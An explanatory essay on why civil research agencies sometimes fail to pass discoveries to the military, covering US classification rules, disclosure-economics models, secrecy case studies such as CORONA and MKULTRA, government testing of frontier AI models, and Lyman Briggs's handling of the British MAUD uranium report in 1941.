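# When civil research agencies do not share breakthroughs with the military

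## How a civil discovery reaches the military, and where it can stop

Civil government agencies fund and carry out research that armed forces and security services could use or would need to defend against. Some of this research never reaches them.

The Office of Technology Assessment, in *The Defense Technology Base* (1988), told the US Congress that military technology came not only from military laboratories but also from universities, other government laboratories, private research institutes and civilian high-tech companies, and that the defence part of this base had become largely inseparable from the rest. Most civil findings reach the military through ordinary publication, since a navy engineer can read the same journals as everyone else. President Reagan's directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) made ordinary publication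 the American rule for "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists normally publish and share widely. A finding may still not reach the military if it sits unpublished, if nobody spots its military use, or if someone thinks it too dangerous to print.

### The terms

A civil agency is a government body outside the military and intelligence services that funds, conducts or tests research, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays university scientists. Defence and security bodies are the armed forces, defence ministries, intelligence services and the agencies that protect national computer networks. American examples are the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government ones, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which guards civil government networks and infrastructure.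 A dual-use technology has both civil and military uses. Lasers, for example, can cut steel or guide bombs.

Classification legally restricts secret information to approved people. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), American officials choose a label according to the harm a leak could do: "Confidential" for damage to national security, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. A study of a flaw in a warship's radar might be labeled "Secret". Only the president, the vice president and officials with written authority can first classify information, and only if the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it. Basic research with no clear link to national security cannot be classified.

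A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. To see a particular file, a person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", meaning that the government has decided they require it for official work. For example, a submarine engineer with a Secret clearance has no right to see the radar study if their work doesn't require it.

Compartmentation divides secret work so that even people with security clearances see only the part they need. On a new aircraft, the engine team might never learn what the radar-absorbing coating contains. The American version is the special access program, which only a few very senior officials can set up.

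### Five steps

A finding that matters to defence has to go through five steps: someone sees its military significance, someone decides to pass it on, a lawful channel exists for doing so, someone with security clearance receives it, and that person acts on it.

The people closest to a civil finding often lack the knowledge to recognise its military significance. Under NSF's *Other Post Award Requirements and Considerations*, grants pay for unclassified, publishable research and give recipients no access to classified information. Yet the lead researcher must promptly warn NSF about any result that might need to be classified. A chemist therefore has to guess what would interest a weapons laboratory without having seen what weapons laboratories do. The 1985 directive also requires the funding agency to judge whether work calls for classification before it awards the grant, and to check again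 periodically. But a grant proposal describes what researchers expect to find, and some results are unexpected. Shea (2004), in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, recounts how scientists at an Australian pest-control centre altered the mousepox virus and unintentionally made one that could infect vaccinated mice. Someone reading a proposal for that work would probably not have foreseen this result.

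The people who decide whether to pass a finding to the military are ordinarily expected to publish it. NSF expects grantees to submit significant results to journals promptly and to share their data. A researcher who raises a security concern risks delaying publication, and perhaps having the best work of their career classified. American export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology and technical data abroad, exempt fundamental research, but Shea notes that the exemption lapses if someone screens the results for sensitive content before publication. A university can therefore lose its exemption by showing a draft to a security official as a precaution.

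A lawful channel exists, at least for results that appear to need classification. Under the Obama administration's order, a grantee or employee who believes a result needs classification but lacks the authority to classify it must protect the result and promptly send it to an agency with the right expertise and authority, which has 30 days to decide. NSF depends on this route, or at least did in 2002, when it told its grantees that it had no original authority to classify. If a result is worrying but falls short of classification, the order does not prevent an NSF official from telling the Navy about it, but it does not specify whom to contact. The 1985 directive bars delaying the paper in the meantime unless a statute allows it.

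That all-or-nothing design was deliberate. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that a good deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication. In 2019, the advisory group JASON studied research security for NSF and still thought the directive valid.

Once an agency classifies a finding, fewer people can receive it. Recipients must meet all the conditions for access, and the agency where the information originated can mark it so that nobody forwards it without its permission. The need-to-know requirement fits discoveries badly, because somebody has to decide that an office needs a piece of information before the office has heard of it. In an emergency that threatens lives or the defence of the country, an agency head may tell people who lack clearance, but a scientific result that develops slowly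 will rarely qualify.

The receiver then has to act on the discovery. In 1941 a British report on a uranium bomb reached the right American official, but he locked it in his safe. Even when the receiver does act, getting equipment into the field can take years. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment warned that the delay between discovery and fielded equipment was growing, and that a three-year head start on the Soviet Union would be lost if the United States then took four years longer to build the equipment.

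Small losses add up over five steps. If each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the share of findings that get through is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. The 80% is an invented figure, but the multiplication holds for any rate. At 90% a step, 59% get through. For nine findings in ten to arrive, each step has to work about 98% of the time. And one bad step can do more harm than five mediocre ones: four steps at 95% and one at 20% let through only 16%.

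In practice, the steps are surely not independent. A result with an obvious military use tends to pass every step and an obscure one tends to fail early, so with an 80% chance of passing each step, the share that reaches the military could be anywhere between 33% and 80%. Even a higher share is less reassuring than it looks, because the findings that drop out would mostly be the obscure ones, which defence bodies are least likely to come across by themselves.

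### Kinds of withholding

Civil findings can fail to reach a defence body for quite different reasons, and fixing one problem may do nothing about another. A defence body that never hears of a finding cannot tell which problem stopped it.

Concealment means that someone understands a finding's value to defence and hides it from a body entitled to have it. Reporting duties, inspections and penalties are the natural answer, and the Obama administration's order has some of these. It bans classifying information to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment. It also requires people to send on a result that seems to need classifying, and officials, contractors and grantees face sanctions if they knowingly or negligently break its provisions. But the duty to send on a result begins only when the person who produced it believes it needs classifying, so a scientist who never suspects this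 breaks no rule by not sending it on.

Sometimes a discovery does not reach the military because nobody recognises its military significance. Threats are useless in such cases, which are also nearly impossible to count because they go unrecorded. People who know both civil and military research might help, such as cleared specialists who spend time in civil laboratories, or civil scientists with enough clearance to learn which problems the military is stuck on.

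Agencies and scientists who refuse on principle do so openly. An agency's charter may limit it to peaceful work, or a scientist may think that secrecy ruins science. The defence body knows what it is missing, so it can bargain over publication rights, pay for its own version of the research or ask lawmakers to settle the matter. Inspections would not help because nothing is hidden.

A report can be delayed without anyone meaning to withhold it. In 1953 The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, complained in an editorial that the Navy had held up an important physics report for weeks while it decided whether to punch two holes or three in the pages. The story may be exaggerated, but such delays are familiar in large offices. The remedy is to set deadlines and name a person who answers for missing them. The 30-day limit on classification decisions is one such deadline.

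The military side also withholds information from civil science, as a current example from AI shows. Under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the NSA decides how strong a model's hacking abilities must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model". (A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time.) The tests behind that decision are classified, although officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". University scientists who want to know whether a new model is near the threshold have no public way to find out what the threshold is.

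The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that one office both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It wants research centres that already do secret work for the Defense Department to act as independent assessors, and accepts that this would take time and money. Independent assessors would improve the checking but would not tell the university scientist much. To do that, the government would have to publish more or clear more civil researchers. The 2009 order invites challenges to classifications that seem improper, but only from people who already have lawful access to the information.

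This last kind of withholding also affects the first of the five steps, because civil scientists who know less about what worries the military are less likely to recognise it in their own results.

### What AI changes

The cases so far assume that a civil agency, or someone it pays, made the discovery. In AI that is now rare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to companies and one to academia, with the rest coming from partnerships between the two and from other bodies. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, using criteria such as record performance or heavy citation, so the list is not a complete count, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much. Developers released 80 of the 95 without the code that trained them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the size of several of their largest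 models, so a civil agency may never see the methods it would need to pass on.

A civil agency can have early access to a company's AI model and hold the results of testing it. The main American example is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. By May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

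A test result differs from an invention. It might show that a model can break into a certain kind of network, which a defence body would badly want to know, but it doesn't explain how to build the model. It also loses its value quickly, because other governments can run their own tests once the company releases the model.

This moves the decision to share, the second of the five steps, from the government to the company. Under the White House's order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, on terms that protect their confidentiality and intellectual property. The order creates no licence or compulsory approval. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that big developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered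 model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Classification is a weak fallback because, on a plain reading of the 2009 order, the government cannot classify a model that a company built with its own money, though it can classify its own tests of the model.

Other steps get easier when a security specialist takes part in testing. NIST describes agreements that support testing in classified settings and allow evaluators from across government to take part, so a specialist can judge a result's significance when it appears, and nobody has to find a cleared reader afterwards. Otherwise, if a tester without the power to classify sends a worrying result up the usual route, the 30 days allowed for a decision could use up the whole 30 days of early access.

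There is no documented case of a civil agency hiding an AI breakthrough from its own country's military. The documented disputes are about who gets early access to companies' models and who runs the tests. Outsiders can follow less and less of this. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that its voluntary testing framework was final, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not released the document, the testing metrics or a start date for companies. By November, the Commerce Department's centre had also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

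## Why agencies hold information back

Of the five steps between a civil finding and its military use, the decision to share the finding depends most on what people stand to gain or lose. Most of the burden of sharing falls on the civil agency, even though the military gets most of the benefit.

### What each side risks and gains

The most obvious risk for a civil agency is that officials will classify its work. Suppose a government materials laboratory tells the Navy that its new coating absorbs radar. If officials classify the coating, the laboratory may have to withdraw a paper, lock up its samples and take a foreign doctoral student off the project, since foreigners can rarely get an American security clearance. The agency also can no longer present the success to Congress in public.

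The agency may also lose control of the subject, because a defence body with a larger budget can take over a promising line of research. NSF resisted something like this in the 1970s, when it refused to leave the funding of cryptography research to the NSA. When an agency competes with intelligence bodies for a job, as the Commerce Department did in 2026 over testing AI models, it strengthens their case each time it admits that a result is a security matter.

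Civil agencies also rely on companies and foreign partners that share information voluntarily and can withdraw. A company that lends an agency an unreleased AI model on confidential terms might stop if the results reached an office it had not agreed to share them with. An oceanographic institute in a neutral country would hesitate to share sea temperatures with an American agency that passed them to the military for hunting submarines.

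In return, a defence body may pay for work that a civil budget cannot support, and officials who bring it useful findings may get a say in security policy. Sharing also protects the agency from blame if an enemy later exploits a weakness it knew about, because a dated warning shows that the agency reported it. But this protection matters little if nobody would ever have found out that the agency knew.

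There is little direct evidence on how civil research agencies decide whether to share information. The nearest official account is *How to Do It?*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which concerns intelligence agencies. The commission found that people who shared information risked criminal, civil and administrative sanctions and could expect few rewards, while those who didn't share faced no punishment. Staff at a civil science agency handle far less secret material and face less legal risk. They probably face a similar imbalance, though, because an official who loses a foreign partner by sharing information has to explain the loss at once, while there is no record of a warning that nobody sent.

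The defence side gets early warning and research it did not pay for. But to get the right research, it has to say what it is looking for, and the request can reveal a weakness. If the Navy asked oceanographers for anything that might reveal a submarine by its wake, foreign navies would learn what worried it. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) quotes an American procurement provision that lets agencies skip full and open competition for a contract when revealing their needs would compromise national security.

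A defence body that accepts a warning becomes responsible for acting on it, and it needs specialists to tell real warnings from false alarms. It therefore has some reason to make only vague requests for information, or none, which gives the civil agency an excuse for sending nothing.

### When silence gives an agency away

Economists have studied a similar problem among sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say nothing, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count them afterwards. A seller with three apples would at least say "three or more". A buyer who hears nothing therefore assumes the box is empty, and the seller does best to state the exact number.

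A civil agency that fears classification wants its finding to look unimportant. Suppose military significance runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the Navy knows that a laboratory has finished a test. If laboratories kept quiet only about results above 0.8, the Navy would take silence to mean 0.9 on average. A result of 0.85 would then look less important if the laboratory disclosed it. Once all the results below 0.9 were out, the Navy would take silence to mean 0.95 on average, and a laboratory with a result of 0.92 would have a reason to disclose it too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until silence meant 1 and every result had been disclosed.

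Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer, and acknowledged that it depends on strong assumptions. The buyer has to be able to check both the product information and whether the salesman has reported everything he knows. A navy can check a radar measurement by repeating it, but it is much harder to check that a laboratory has not withheld other measurements.

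Unravelling also fails if disclosure is costly. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides, explains a model from the early 1980s in which a firm pays a fixed cost to disclose. For a civil agency, the cost might be a lost partner or a year's delay to a paper. Call it c, on the same scale as significance. An agency whose finding has significance T is indifferent between speaking and silence when

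T + c = (1 + T)/2, so T = 1 − 2c.

The right-hand side is the average of all values between T and 1, which the Navy infers when the agency stays silent. If c is 0.1, the agency hides every finding above 0.8, even though the Navy is certain the agency has one.

### When nobody knows whether a finding exists

The military usually doesn't know whether there is anything to ask for. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. In the theory that later researchers adopted most, investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, and a manager with no news cannot prove it. Silence therefore makes investors only mildly suspicious, and managers can hide bad news by saying nothing.

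The same reasoning applies to a civil agency if "bad news" means high military significance. Suppose a radar network has a flaw whose seriousness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With probability p, a civil laboratory has measured how serious it is. The military knows p but not whether the laboratory has measured it. The laboratory can show a true result or say nothing, and it wants the military's estimate to be as low as possible.

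It will disclose any result lower than the estimate the military would form after silence, and hide any result above it. The dividing line, t, therefore equals that estimate. To find it, consider the two ways in which silence can arise:

- The laboratory has no result. This has probability 1 − p, and the average seriousness is then 1/2.
- The laboratory has a result above t and hides it. This has probability p(1 − t), and the average seriousness is then (1 + t)/2.

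The military's estimate after silence is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

The top simplifies to (1 − pt²)/2 and the bottom to 1 − pt. Multiplying out gives

pt² − 2t + 1 = 0, so t = [1 − √(1 − p)]/p.

The equation's other solution is greater than 1, so it falls outside the scale. For p = 0.5, t = (1 − 0.707)/0.5 ≈ 0.59. For p = 0.9, t = (1 − 0.316)/0.9 ≈ 0.76.

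| Chance that the laboratory has a result (p) | Threshold (t) | Share of results it hides | Share of silences that hide a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

At p = 0.5, the laboratory reports the less serious 59% of its results and hides the rest, which the military needs most. The hidden results average 0.79 in seriousness, but the military's estimate is only 0.59. As p rises, the military grows more suspicious of silence and the laboratory hides less, but the most serious results are always the last it starts to report. For the laboratory to hide only 1% of its results, p would have to be about 0.9999.

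All of this assumes that the laboratory wants its result to look minor. A laboratory that hopes for defence money wants the flaw to look serious, so it hides minor results instead. At p = 0.5 it hides only results below 0.41, and the military loses little by not hearing of them. A civil agency's hopes of funding and fears of classification therefore affect which findings it hides, as well as how many.

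### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the laboratory understands its own result. If the staff fail to see its military significance, they don't report it, but they aren't trying to hide it. The more often that happens, the easier it is for someone else to hide a result on purpose.

The simple version also assumes that the laboratory cares only about looking unimportant, but most civil scientists would not want their country's radar to fail. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, studied senders whose aims broadly match the receiver's, and found that a company's managers would then reveal extremely bad news and withhold moderately bad news. A laboratory of this kind would report a flaw that could blind the whole network and might keep quiet about one that degraded it by a tenth. This seems more realistic for civil agencies than the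 simple version, and it is more reassuring about the worst findings.

Reputation also matters because agencies deal with one another for decades. Smith notes that company managers disclose bad news more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. Civil agencies could have similar motives, though few of them answer to shareholders.

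The model also omits penalties. If hiding a result carried an expected penalty of 0.1 on the same scale, the threshold at p = 0.5 would rise from 0.59 to 0.68, so the laboratory would hide 32% of its results instead of 41%. However, Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, found that over a wide range of conditions, larger damages lead a seller to disclose less. In that model the damages go to the buyer, who will therefore pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing, which makes silence more profitable. This effect probably wouldn't carry over to government, because a disciplinary hearing does not compensate the Navy.

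Finding out which tests civil agencies have run may do more good than punishing them for silence. In Dye's model in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors sometimes learn whether a firm has received information, but not what it is. The more likely they are to learn this, the more the firm discloses. A list of civil projects and their completion dates could have a similar effect for a defence body, and would be much easier to negotiate than access to the results.

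An agency may also disclose a result it has withheld after news arrives from another source. According to Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), managers may release withheld information after investors learn bad news independently, if the information shows that things are better than investors feared. Likewise, a laboratory that had withheld a flaw rating of 0.7 might disclose it after a foreign report convinced the military that the rating was 0.9.

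### When nobody can check a report

Much of what a civil agency could tell the military is opinion. If an official says that a line of research "could matter in ten years", no measurement would settle whether the official believes it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies reports of this kind, which the sender can distort freely. It shows that the sender divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reveals only which range the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, reports can carry more information when the two sides' goals are more similar.

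A standard example uses the same scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the agency wants the military to react to every problem as though it were 0.1 less serious than it is, and each side dislikes overreaction and underreaction equally. The agency can't credibly give an exact figure, because the military would expect it to understate the problem. The most it can convey is whether a problem is "minor" (below 0.7) or "serious" (above 0.7). The military reads these as 0.35 and 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. For a problem of exactly 0.7, the agency wants a reaction of 0.6, which is halfway between those readings, so either word suits it equally well. It prefers "minor" for any problem below 0.7 and "serious" for any above, so it has no reason to lie.

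The agency can use five grades if the gap between the two sides shrinks to 0.02, but the military can learn nothing from any report once the gap reaches 0.25. In *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, laboratory subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Messages became less informative as the players' preferences diverged, although the theory's most informative outcome did not fully explain their behavior.

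An agency that fears an overreaction may therefore be vague because nobody would believe a more precise answer, not because it is careless or concealing something. More reporting forms would not help much, but a promise not to classify a result without consulting the agency might, because it would bring the two sides' aims closer together.

### Secrecy that protects research

Joseph and Poznansky argue that secrecy inside government can also be useful, because it can save radical projects that open review would kill. They distinguish this internal secrecy, which keeps information from colleagues and superiors, from external secrecy, which keeps it from foreign rivals.

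The argument concerns a researcher who has a risky idea and a manager who has to approve it. A pilot study would show whether the idea works, but whoever authorises the pilot takes most of the blame if it causes a scandal or wastes money. In an open organisation, the researcher has to ask first, and the manager refuses. Secrecy lets the researcher run the pilot quietly and ask for approval once there is evidence that the idea is promising.

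This can happen even when the two people want exactly the same thing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot has a 30% chance of success and causes 1.5 units of political trouble for whoever starts it. A success is worth 10 units to each of them, and putting it into use causes 6 units of trouble for whoever approves it. At each stage, the other person has half as much trouble.

- A manager who approves the pilot openly expects 0.3 × (10 − 6) − 1.5 = −0.3, and so refuses.
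- A researcher who runs it secretly expects 0.3 × (10 − 3) − 1.5 = 0.6, and so goes ahead.
- A manager who doesn't know about the pilot expects 0.3 × (10 − 6) − 0.75 = 0.45.

Joseph and Poznansky show that a manager who is better off not knowing may choose not to check on the researcher, even if checking is free and perfectly accurate.

Their more encouraging case is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. It began in the 1950s as an Air Force project called WS-117L, which was secret from the Soviet Union but open to the Air Force's own leaders. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, barred anyone from building even a mock-up without his approval. He refused to start serious development because he distrusted unproven technology and the administration wanted to cut less urgent defence spending. Officers on the project then planned to announce its cancellation and restart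 it covertly under the CIA.

This is good evidence that open review was blocking the satellite, but weaker evidence that secrecy saved it, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 changed many minds about satellites before CORONA began. Joseph and Poznansky themselves treat the period after Sputnik as a separate case.

Their other case is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control, which seems to offer little support for secrecy. In 1953 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, set aside $300,000 for it outside normal financial controls. The chemist Sidney Gottlieb and his team secretly gave people LSD without their consent. One of them, Frank Olson, a civilian Army employee, died in a fall from a hotel window nine days later. Dulles wrote Gottlieb a critical letter but did not widen the inquiry, and the experiments continued. Gottlieb eventually concluded that the drugs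 were too unpredictable to be useful.

The behaviour fits the theory, since managers repeatedly avoided learning details that would have obliged them to act. But nobody can tell from two chosen cases how often secrecy leads to a breakthrough such as a satellite rather than an abuse such as MKULTRA. Joseph and Poznansky expect a larger share of ideas to fail after secret research than after open research, but argue that the rare successes can be large enough to justify the secrecy. That calculation leaves out the harm to people like Olson unless someone assigns it a value.

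Both projects also belonged to defence and intelligence bodies, which, unlike most civil agencies, can spend money without explaining it. Still, a civil team with a half-tested idea has a similar reason to wait before telling the military, because an early report might lead someone to cancel or classify the work before anyone knows whether it is any good.

### The cost of not sharing

The 9/11 Commission examined the danger of sharing too little. In January 2000 the NSA had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al-Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. Other agencies could have had it by asking, but none did. In other cases, agencies sent information through a compartmented channel that too few people could see, or rules forbade them from sharing information that someone had requested.

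The commission blamed the "need-to-know" rule for much of this. The rule makes officials guess in advance who will need a piece of information, and it is based on the assumption that the danger of a leak outweighs the benefit of wider sharing. The commission thought the rule was out of date now that the Cold War was over, though it accepted that spies were still a concern. It wanted agencies to separate the facts in each report from the sources and methods behind them, so that more people could read at least the facts. Officials could then search one another's databases and request more information, and the system would record who had looked at what.

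A civil research agency could do something similar by telling the Navy that a type of sonar has a flaw while withholding the company's name and the test method. This would protect some of the trust that agencies fear losing if they share. It works less well when the discovery is the method itself.

The commission's evidence is biased because its investigators were looking back from a catastrophe. They found cases where sharing might have helped, but had no reason to count the leaks that secrecy had prevented. Their point about incentives doesn't depend on that count, but it proved hard to act on. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a 2004 law created a director of national intelligence and required steps to improve the sharing of terrorism information. The commission later gave the government Ds for both changing the incentives and sharing across government, according to OODA Loop's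 *Can We Hold Them Back a Grade*.

The commission and Joseph and Poznansky disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different stages. Secrecy helps a risky idea before the pilot study, when there is little to share, but the information about al-Hazmi already existed and had an obvious use. A sensible rule might let researchers keep an idea to themselves until the pilot ends and then require them to report it. However, the researchers decide when the pilot has ended, and outsiders can't tell an unfinished study from a finished one that someone is withholding.

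## The uranium research of 1939 to 1944

In 1941 Lyman Briggs, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, locked a British report in his safe. The Bureau was a civil laboratory in the US Commerce Department that tested materials and maintained the country's standards for weights and measures. It is now NIST, which houses the department's AI testing centre. Briggs's handling of the report is probably the closest historical match to a civil agency keeping a breakthrough from the military. The match is imperfect because the breakthrough was British and also reached Washington by a second route.

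### The Uranium Committee

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms broke roughly in half when neutrons hit them. This process, called fission, releases a great deal of energy and more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Physicists soon saw that such a chain reaction might power an engine or a bomb. In October 1939, President Roosevelt heard the contents of a letter from Albert Einstein that warned of the bomb and of German interest in it. He set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium and made Briggs its chairman.

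According to the government's 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, two of the committee's three official members were Colonel Adamson of Army Ordnance and Commander Hoover of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. The armed forces therefore heard everything the committee heard. Adamson doubted that anyone could build an atomic bomb.

On 1 November the committee told Roosevelt that uranium might one day power submarines or make bombs far more destructive than any in existence. It recommended buying fifty tons of uranium oxide and four tons of graphite for experiments at Columbia University. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), a history written for the US Energy Department, records that the first government money, $6,000, came in February 1940. The committee did not meet again until late April.

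There were good scientific reasons for caution. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the form that slow neutrons split easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and less than 2% heavier, so the two are extremely hard to separate. Gosling notes that a single instrument of the best kind available in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram. Enrico Fermi, who led the Columbia experiments, saw little likelihood of a bomb.

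Briggs's temperament and his agency's habits probably slowed the work further. In February 1940 he told Military Intelligence that the Bureau was doing "very few projects" for the War Department, according to NIST's official history, *World War II Research (1941-45)*. A year later Karl Compton, the president of MIT, complained that Briggs was "by nature slow, conservative, methodical" and that secrecy held him back even more.

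In June 1940 the committee became part of the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush removed the two officers and barred foreign-born scientists from membership for security reasons. This excluded Fermi and Leo Szilard, the two people who had done the most to get a chain reaction going. Bush also stopped publication of uranium research, so physicists outside the project could no longer follow it in the journals.

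More money came with the change, but the large sums arrived only in 1942:

| Period | Federal spending on atomic research | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| July 1940 to June 1941 | $468,000 | $39,000 |
| July to December 1941 | $453,000 | $75,000 |
| January to June 1942 | $4.2 million | $696,000 |

### What the MAUD Committee concluded

American work in these years concentrated on slow neutrons, which suit a reactor, although a bomb needs fast ones. If each fission causes two more, the number of fissions has to double about 81 times to use up a kilogram of uranium-235, which contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms (2⁸¹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴). With fast neutrons each doubling takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole kilogram could fission in under a millionth of a second. Slow neutrons take so much longer that the metal would blow itself apart before much of it had fissioned.

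The other question was how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump of metal, and a larger lump loses a smaller share of them because it has less surface for its volume. Above a certain size, the critical mass, enough neutrons stay inside for the chain reaction to grow. To find that size, physicists have to calculate how neutrons spread through the metal. *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), a history of the bomb project's computing, found that Americans had done little or no research on this before they saw the British work.

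The British work had started with two refugees at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. As enemy aliens, they could not join secret war work, which left them free to think about uranium. In March 1940 they estimated that a bomb might need only one to ten kilograms of pure uranium-235. Most physicists had assumed it would need many tons, which only a ship could have carried. Their colleague Mark Oliphant took the calculation to the government's scientific advisers, and a group of physicists known as the MAUD Committee spent the next year checking it. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, drafted the committee's report in July 1941, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

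The committee had begun "with more skepticism than belief", according to its report, reproduced in the Nuclear Museum's *MAUD Committee Report*. The committee now thought that a bomb with about 25 pounds (11 kg) of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. A separation plant costing about £5 million could make a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month. The material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. A double gun would set the bomb off by firing together two pieces of uranium, each too small to explode alone. The whole device would fit in a modern bomber.

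Complete fission of 25 pounds would release as much energy as about 200,000 tons of TNT. The cautious estimate of 1,800 tons therefore implies that less than 1% of the uranium would fission before the bomb blew apart. Other estimates were much too optimistic. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kg of uranium and was not ready until the summer of 1945. The American project cost nearly $2 billion, against about $20 million for the British plant, although the American figure also covered several rival plants, a second type of bomb and the rest of the project. The committee also dismissed plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb.

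Even so, the report was a breakthrough because it got the main point right and turned a speculation into a project whose cost an engineer could estimate. The committee admitted that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, since even the smallest possible bomb would take a great deal of time and money. A government would therefore have to commit itself based on a calculation, which made the reputation of the people who had done the calculation unusually important. Gosling says that the British scientists had plenty of credibility in Washington.

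### The papers in Briggs's safe

The MAUD Committee knew that the Americans were working mostly on uranium as a source of power. British officials sent its minutes and reports to Briggs and heard almost nothing back. In late August 1941 Oliphant flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar, and visited Briggs to find out why he had barely responded.

The Nuclear Museum's *Britain’s Early Input* (2014) quotes Oliphant's recollection of the visit. He said that Briggs, "this inarticulate and unimpressive man", had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee, and that he was "amazed and distressed". Oliphant was hardly a neutral witness, but Samuel Allison, a Chicago physicist who had recently joined the committee, gave some support to his story. Allison was surprised to learn that Briggs had not kept its members informed. He remembered Oliphant coming to a meeting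 and plainly saying "bomb". Oliphant told them that the bomb would cost $25 million and that Britain had neither the money nor the people to build it.

Briggs's motives are unclear. The papers were secret and belonged to an ally at war, so he may have thought it proper to lock them up. He may also have missed their importance, since his own programme was about reactors. There is no good evidence that he meant to hide them from the armed forces. The Army and Navy officers had left his committee more than a year before, so if he had circulated the papers, nearly all the readers would have been civilian physicists. This looks like a delay, made worse by secrecy rules, rather than concealment.

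Despite the secrecy around the report, British discussions of it probably gave Soviet intelligence its first news of the atomic bomb programme, according to *The MAUD Report*, a page from OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information.

### How much time the safe cost

Bush did not depend on Briggs for the report. In mid-July, some six weeks before Oliphant's visit, the NDRC's office in London sent a draft to him and to James Conant, the president of Harvard, who had just taken over the NDRC when Bush moved up to a larger organisation. The order of events in 1941 was as follows:

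| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Reviewers from the National Academy of Sciences meet Briggs's committee |
| 17 May | The reviewers endorse more uranium research but discuss bombs only in connection with slow neutrons |
| Mid-July | Bush and Conant receive the draft MAUD report |
| Late August | Oliphant learns that Briggs has locked up the British papers |
| 9 October | Bush briefs Roosevelt, who approves a fast research effort |
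| 6 November | A further academy review broadly confirms the British findings |
| 6 December | Conant announces an "all out" effort |

Gosling credits the MAUD report with helping the American programme "turn the corner" and describes Bush and Conant as acting on it at once. They brought in Fermi to lead the theoretical work and asked the academy for another review, this time of critical mass and destructive power. The Nuclear Museum gives more of the credit to Oliphant, as the catalyst who provided the final push. Both accounts can be partly right. Oliphant roused influential physicists, especially Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, but Lawrence had been pressing Bush to speed up since early 1941, and the men with access to Roosevelt already had the report.

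After mid-July, then, Briggs's locking the British reports in his safe probably did little harm at the top of the government. The more serious harm would have come earlier. The academy's first reviewers considered the "possible military aspects of atomic fission", as their chairman, Arthur Compton, wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, and met with Briggs's committee on 30 April. Americans had been in touch with the British group since the previous autumn. If Briggs already had British papers on fast neutrons by then and had shared them, the reviewers might have asked in April what Bush had to ask them in the summer.

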